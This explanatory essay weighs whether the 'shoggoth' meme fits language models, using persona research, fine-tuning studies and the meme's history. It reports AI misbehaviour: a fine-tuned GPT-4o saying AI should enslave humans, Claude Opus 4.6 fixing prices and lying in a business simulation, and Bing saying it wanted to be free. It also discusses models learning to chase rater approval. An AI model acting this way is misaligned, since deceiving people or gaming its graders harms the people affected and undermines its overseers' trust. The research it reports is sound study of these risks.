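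Training tends to reuse what a model already has, which is one reason to expect the Assistant to explain most of the model's behaviour. Pretraining has taught the model to simulate many kinds of people pursuing many kinds of goals, so adapting one of them is easier than building a new agent from scratch. Marks and colleagues compare this to how evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. However, reinforcement learning alone has taken networks from random parameters to superhuman play at chess and Go, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without any persona.

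Other evidence comes from running models outside the chat format. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a hidden agent should have goals outside conversations too, and they don't usually see such goals there.

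But they found an exception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide its task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave heads and tails about even odds.

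So post-training affected more than the Assistant's own lines. The model might have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or learned to predict that events go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the model writes. In all three explanations, the preference is for a dice problem over mass poisoning, which is neither alien nor hidden. The result is therefore some evidence against the strict operating-system view, but it gives the meme little support. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter.

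### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested more directly what later training changes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions.

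In a control experiment, the user asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the model did not become broadly misaligned.

The persona selection model explains both results by treating each training example as evidence about who is speaking:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being helpful and 1% to it being malicious. A helpful assistant would slip a security hole into someone's code one time in a thousand, and a malicious one half the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice rises from 1% to about 83%. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probability stays at about 1%. Marks and colleagues think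 it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating, partly because post-trained models have a few features that their base models lack.

Optimists can take the experiment as support for the third step. If fine-tuning only taught a model when to produce certain text, training on code should mostly have changed its code. Instead, the model also began wishing people harm, as readers of novels might expect of a character who sabotages a stranger's program. Marks and colleagues also report that Wang and others found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the effect and that, in pretraining text, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

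Pessimists can reply that if a few thousand coding examples are enough to undo a friendly manner, it was never more than a mask. This is a serious worry about how stable the assistant is, but it doesn't follow that the examples exposed a monster underneath. The control experiment makes that hard to believe, because the code should have loosened a mask whether or not the user asked for it, and it didn't when the user had asked. The character that appeared also resembled a human villain more than an alien mind.

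The experiment is consistent with the comparison to an actress. If her script had her sabotaging a customer's software, she would conclude that she had been cast as the villain and play the other scenes accordingly. But this explanation makes her what Marks and colleagues call a faithful actor, one who always plays the part as written, so her private aims make no difference to what the audience sees. She would have to depart from the script at some point to be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky fears, and this experiment gives no sign that she does.

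### What reinforcement learning adds

All of this evidence is more reassuring if post-training mainly brings out what pretraining put there. Marks and colleagues say researchers don't understand well how far this is true. One study they cite found that models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text, while another found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to gain abilities their base models lacked. Marks and colleagues expect that massively scaling up post-training will give goals that don't belong to any persona more opportunity to develop, but they did not find that the Assistant's character became a worse guide to behaviour when developers scaled it up substantially in 2025.

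Colin Fraser describes the shoggoth as a product of post-training. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he calls Claude a fictional character and the shoggoth its real author, which wants only to produce text likely to please the raters. That motive is more plausible than a mysterious goal left over from pretraining, because post-training rewards it directly.

Training on many different tasks could strengthen this motive, because working out what the grader rewards and supplying it helps in almost all of them, while a habit such as checking code for a common bug helps only in coding.

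In Davis's dialogue, Doomimir adds that raters make mistakes, so training favours an AI that models the rating process over one that takes on the values its developers hoped to teach. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but doubts that it fits the evidence. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when the data contain twenty noisy labels for each correct one, provided that no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. She asks why biased ratings shouldn't also reduce performance only slightly. But her condition fails if raters consistently make the same mistake, such as preferring a flattering answer to a true one.

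If a model did come to work for the grade, the appeal to human text would be weaker, because later training would have made approval its aim, even if it had learned what approval is by reading about people. But the Assistant itself could become a character who works for the grade, as many students do, without any hidden agent behind it. Its behaviour might then look just like that of a separate system using the Assistant to get the grade.

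### Humanlike motives and safe ones

The student who works for the grade is human, but that doesn't make him safe to put in charge of a power station. In a simulation described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. They expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They see an advantage in this, because researchers know what those traits look like and can search for them inside a model, but the behaviour could still be harmful.

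Soares has argued that even a faithful copy of human thinking could produce inhuman results. He imagines an AI that learns to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. Such an AI would soon notice that it was not human, ask what its own motives really were, and consider how far they overlapped with those of the people trying to use it. If its underlying motives differed from von Neumann's, the same habits of thought could lead it to very different conclusions.

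The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For example, a model might follow instructions because of some attraction to orderly text that no human shares. People could rely on this motive if it still worked in situations where the model was able to do serious damage.

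Davis's characters Simplicia and Doomimir discuss a video-game agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right, because the goals of reaching the coin and going right had always led to the same behaviour in training. Simplicia points out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure beforehand, because developers of a powerful enough system would have to.

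## Whether the picture misleads even where part of it is true

The last step of the objection, that the monster misleads, could be right even if models are alien in some ways, because it is partly about how people read a picture. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, made roughly this argument in 2024. In a comment on *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?*, 1a3orn links to an earlier exchange about whether "LLMs are shoggoths" is propaganda. According to 1a3orn, the phrase shifts in that exchange between meaning that models are psychopathic and meaning only that they think differently from humans.

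Few people would deny that models think differently from humans in some respects, such as in how Claude adds 36 and 59. The claim that models are psychopathic is much more doubtful. 1a3orn thought people would do better to examine such claims one by one than together in an "emotionally-loaded image", and compared the meme to saying that a government policy is like *1984*. People make that comparison because everyone knows how to feel about the novel, but anyone who tries to work out which part of it the policy resembles will find nothing.

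The word "shoggoth" suggests both that a model is alien and that it is hostile, so evidence for one claim can look like evidence for the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has hostile aims, then learns about the unusual way Claude adds numbers. A hostile model would probably be about as likely to add this way as a friendly one, so the estimate should stay near 10%. Someone who takes the finding as evidence that Claude is a "shoggoth" may become more afraid anyway.

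How a model thinks has some bearing on what it wants. We expect strangers to have roughly human motives partly because their brains are built like ours. We can't make the same inference about a machine, and Pachocki's warning about alien minds relies on this. But lacking that reason for confidence should make us less sure what a model's motives are, not lead us to conclude that it is a psychopath.

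People easily apply the shoggoth label to human-like behaviour, as they did with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. *Behold the AI shoggoth*, a June 2023 *Economist* essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, recounts how a pre-release version of the chatbot told Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive". A friend of Roose's in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Yet wanting to be free is a very human wish, and fictional robots have been expressing it for a century. When a reader in the 2024 thread offered Bing's behaviour as a striking illustration of the shoggoth, the person who started the thread replied that being manipulative, silly, sycophantic or nasty is "pretty human".

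Lambert describes a branch of the meme's lore in which people treat any slip in the assistant's persona as a glimpse of what is underneath. His example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of a set of odd tokens that triggered bizarre behaviour in models. This is better evidence of something alien than Bing's outburst, because no person starts behaving bizarrely after reading a particular username. But it is evidence about how the model works, and it doesn't suggest that the model wants anything.

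The comparison to an actress has a similar problem. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia agrees that the comparison is trivially true if it only means that models which pass for human aren't human. But she says Doomimir seemed to be using it to rule out every plan for making AI safe by having it imitate people. He answers that you can't tell from a system's outward appearance what goals it is steering towards, even if current models aren't yet capable of anything deadly.

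Doomimir's answer gives the meme's defenders a modest but substantive claim, that a friendly manner is weak evidence of friendly aims. This is true of salesmen as well as chatbots, and a smiley face on a stick illustrates it well. But the claim doesn't require a monster behind the smiley face, and the optimists object to the monster.

### The defence from Lovecraft

Some defenders say that the critics have misunderstood what a shoggoth is. Robert_AIZI had suggested that a model might be a pile of masks with no true self. One defender replied in 2023 that a shoggoth might turn out to be just that sort of thing, if we could understand one, which we can't. The defender said the creature was chosen deliberately because it doesn't have motivations in the way that humans do. But the defender had talked that day to someone who took it for a generic monster, and accepted that most people probably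 misunderstand the meme for the same reason.

One defence of the meme blames the misunderstanding on readers who don't know Lovecraft. Robert_AIZI, who hadn't read Lovecraft's novella, accepted the correction about what a shoggoth is but still objected to the meme, replying that an image can communicate badly once enough people have a misconception about it. The misconception also affects how people answer the question Robert_AIZI cared about most, whether humanity could coexist with a powerful language model. People who picture a weird alien tend to conclude that it couldn't, whereas people who picture a pile of masks may think it could, as long as the model keeps to the friendly ones. Robert_AIZI still thought the analogy conveyed a lot in few words.

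Robert_AIZI seems right about communication, but may have conceded too much about Lovecraft. The novella's shoggoths are strange in ways that are a fairly good fit for a system that learns by predicting human text. They take orders in language, though it isn't clear what language means to them, and long after their makers are gone they still imitate their makers' voices and carve crude copies of their murals. But Lovecraft also writes that they developed a "semi-stable brain" and a sometimes stubborn will, and they destroyed the civilisation that made them. Reading the novella might dispel the idea that a shoggoth is a scheming villain, but someone who knows the story well has more reason to associate the picture with a deadly revolt than someone who sees only a blob with eyes.

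### What people take from the comparison

Goujon and Ricci help explain why people who compare a language model to a shoggoth also bring in the plot of the shoggoth's story. Scientists often use analogies to explain something unfamiliar by something better known, as Ernest Rutherford did when he modelled the atom on the solar system. A student who knows that planets circle the sun can work out what the electrons are supposed to do. But Goujon and Ricci say that a language model and a shoggoth are alike in that humans cannot understand either of them. The comparison lets people agree that they are dealing with something unknown, which could turn out well or badly.

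This is a real use, but it means nobody can learn how a model works by thinking about shoggoths. People know about shoggoths' appearance, servitude and revolt, so these are the features they are most likely to attribute to models. Goujon and Ricci point out that the analogy extends Lovecraft's story of a species ruined by its own servants, the fate some AI researchers predict for humanity.

The study collected Twitter posts that mentioned shoggoths together with AI, and after cleaning had 1,271 posts and 630 images from the ten years up to January 2024. It traces the comparison to 2015, when Google researchers developed DeepDream, a program that filled ordinary photographs with eyes and animal parts. A Reddit user who saw one of these images asked whether it had created a shoggoth. People were then using the word only to describe how a picture looked, and they didn't apply it to language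 models themselves until the drawing of December 2022.

Goujon and Ricci distinguish two uses of the meme. In "letting-know", people show that they belong to a community that follows AI closely, for instance by buying shoggoth mugs and soft toys. In "knowing-how", people use the picture to teach, as Helen Toner did when she explained the stages of training. A teacher needs the parts of the picture to match the parts of the system, but a soft toy can show membership even if its owner and everyone who sees it disagree about what it means.

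The variants that Goujon and Ricci collected cast doubt on one admirer's claim that the meme has conveyed its central idea through thousands of remixes. In January 2023 a user added a speech bubble in which the masked shoggoth says it only exhibits behaviours that its creators engineered, which put the blame for ChatGPT's faults on OpenAI. A "Shoggoth GF" series about girlfriends uses the mask to portray women as manipulative. Some shy or neurodivergent people saw the mask as the face that society makes them wear, which turns the monster into the sympathetic character.

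None of this shows whether the picture changes what people believe about AI, because Goujon and Ricci studied posts and didn't test readers. Researchers could show the drawing to one randomly chosen group and a plain diagram of the same training stages to another, then ask both groups whether a model reasons like a person and, separately, whether it wants to harm people. If the drawing affected only the answers about reasoning, 1a3orn's worry would look misplaced. For now, both sides rely mostly on anecdotes, like the conversation about the generic monster. O'Toole also saw a motive in the picture, but a handful of such readers isn't enough to establish how common that reading is.

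### Reasons to keep the word

The Lightcone team says "shoggoth" to guard against the opposite mistake. The employee who reported this habit argued that saying "I asked Claude" pushes people towards thinking of a model as a person. With "I asked shoggoth", the team also doesn't have to say which model they used.

The worry is reasonable, since a chatbot with a human name and a pleasant manner invites people to treat it as a friend. But "shoggoth" reminds people both that they don't understand the model and that they shouldn't trust it, as 1a3orn complained. Those are different things, since people trust aspirin without understanding how it works. Saying "the model" would avoid the human name just as well without bringing in a monster. If the persona selection model is right, giving up "Claude" also has a drawback, because the name refers to the assistant character, whose traits are usually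 the best guide to what the system will do.

Lambert defends the meme as a joke about our ignorance. He thinks the joke is in many ways stronger than ever, and says the latest scaling-up of reinforcement learning is "brewing strong things". For him, the underlying technical question is whether later training conceals a stable agent, selects an existing persona or constructs a new one. Someone who uses the meme only to admit ignorance should leave all three possibilities open, but the drawing of a creature holding up a mask shows the first, a concealed agent.

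The picture also suits a permanent mystery better than a research problem that people are making progress on, because Lovecraft's horrors will always be beyond human comprehension. Nobody knew about the memorised table of last digits in Claude, for example, until researchers traced it, and then it was easy to follow.

In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner includes "Shoggoth" in a list of loaded terms. Turner quotes an older complaint about programmers who name a piece of code "understand" and then half-believe that it understands. The suggested test is to rename the code something like G0034 and see whether anyone can still be convinced. The same test works on the meme. "G0034 predicts text, and we don't know how" is still convincing under the neutral name, but "G0034 is hiding behind its politeness" clearly needs evidence.

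Turner's list also includes "reward", "learning" and "hallucination", and Turner grants that some of the terms are useful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, *Dreams of AI alignment*, agreed that suggestive terms are bad but thought they do less harm once people have enough technical experience to detach the words from their old associations. That is a fair defence of using the terms among engineers, but a much weaker one of using them with newspaper readers, who have only the associations.

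The technical arguments about motives are forecasts about future systems, but the drawing has "GPT-3", a model that already existed, written above the monster. This matters because people who defend analogies in general say that the public needs something short and vivid, and that long technical arguments exist for anyone who wants them. That would be a good reply if the picture were a rough summary of those arguments, but it describes a different system.

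### A monster made of human writing

Farrell and Shalizi agree with the optimists that models are made from human writing, and think the shoggoth is a good picture of them for that reason. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), a longer version of the essay, starts from Shalizi's 2012 argument that the first vast, inhuman systems for processing information, the self-regulating market and bureaucracy, appeared two centuries ago. These systems have no humanlike purpose, but they tend relentlessly to expand.

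Before modern markets and bureaucracies, people mostly traded and governed through personal ties, such as those with a local lord or a neighbour who sold grain. Such ties are easy to understand but can't coordinate millions of strangers. A market can, because each price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, and a bureaucracy does something similar with its categories and forms. Nobody inside either system can grasp the whole. Farrell thinks a language model is a newer and much smaller system of the same kind. It would overwhelm anyone who could see all of it at once, yet it contains only a condensation of what people have said and written.

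Shalizi's own summary, *On Shoggothim* (2023), borrows the term "cultural technologies" from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and compares models to library catalogues rather than to individual minds. It also notes that, unlike models, their older relatives, markets and states, run on human beings as well as taking in the products of human intelligence.

On this reading, the last step of the objection does not follow from the first. A system could consist entirely of human material and still be monstrous in its scale, just as a stock market crash can ruin people no trader wished to harm. But the monster Farrell and Shalizi describe has no hidden aims, unlike the creature that frightens pessimists. In a later Programmable Mutter post, *Kevin Roose's Shoggoth*, Farrell places himself among those who believe that models are incapable of self-motivated agency. He describes Roose as playing "choose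 your own adventure" with a very complicated answer generator.

The comparison with a catalogue fits today's models less well than the comparison with a market does. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and fixed prices with its competitors, which a catalogue doesn't do. Developers now train models heavily on carrying out tasks, and what a model learns from that isn't simply a digest of what people wrote. Farrell and Shalizi's reading still fits the base model well.

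### The monster as a kind of person

In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), the linguist Jiří Milička separates the model from the characters it simulates. In this view, we should describe the model in human terms only as a metaphor, but we can cautiously describe the characters that way because it helps to predict what they will do. Milička thinks the shoggoth captures the characters' changeability and a certain inhumanness well, but objects that it dehumanises them without getting rid of the human comparison. A monster still has a place near the bottom of a scale of human qualities. Milička argues that a model can't be on that scale at all and so can't be cold-hearted, "just as atoms cannot be hot".

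Lightcone's usage supports this. The employee's examples were "shoggoth said" and "shoggoth did", which still describe the model as someone who speaks and acts, although the word was meant to stop people treating it as a person. The drawing also reverses Milička's distinction. Human terms help to describe the assistant character but don't describe the network, yet the drawing shows the character as a prop on a stick and the network as a living creature with eyes.

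Milička goes further and says that the people who use the metaphor are mainly those who feel threatened by AI, and that it expresses an aversion to sharing the world with humanlike machines. This is harder to accept, because Toner used the drawing to explain training, and fear seems an unlikely reason to buy a soft toy. The complaint about dehumanising is also strongest if the characters can be wronged, which the people in this dispute have not settled. The point about the scale doesn't depend on that, since a picture can mislead people about a model whether or not it wrongs anyone.
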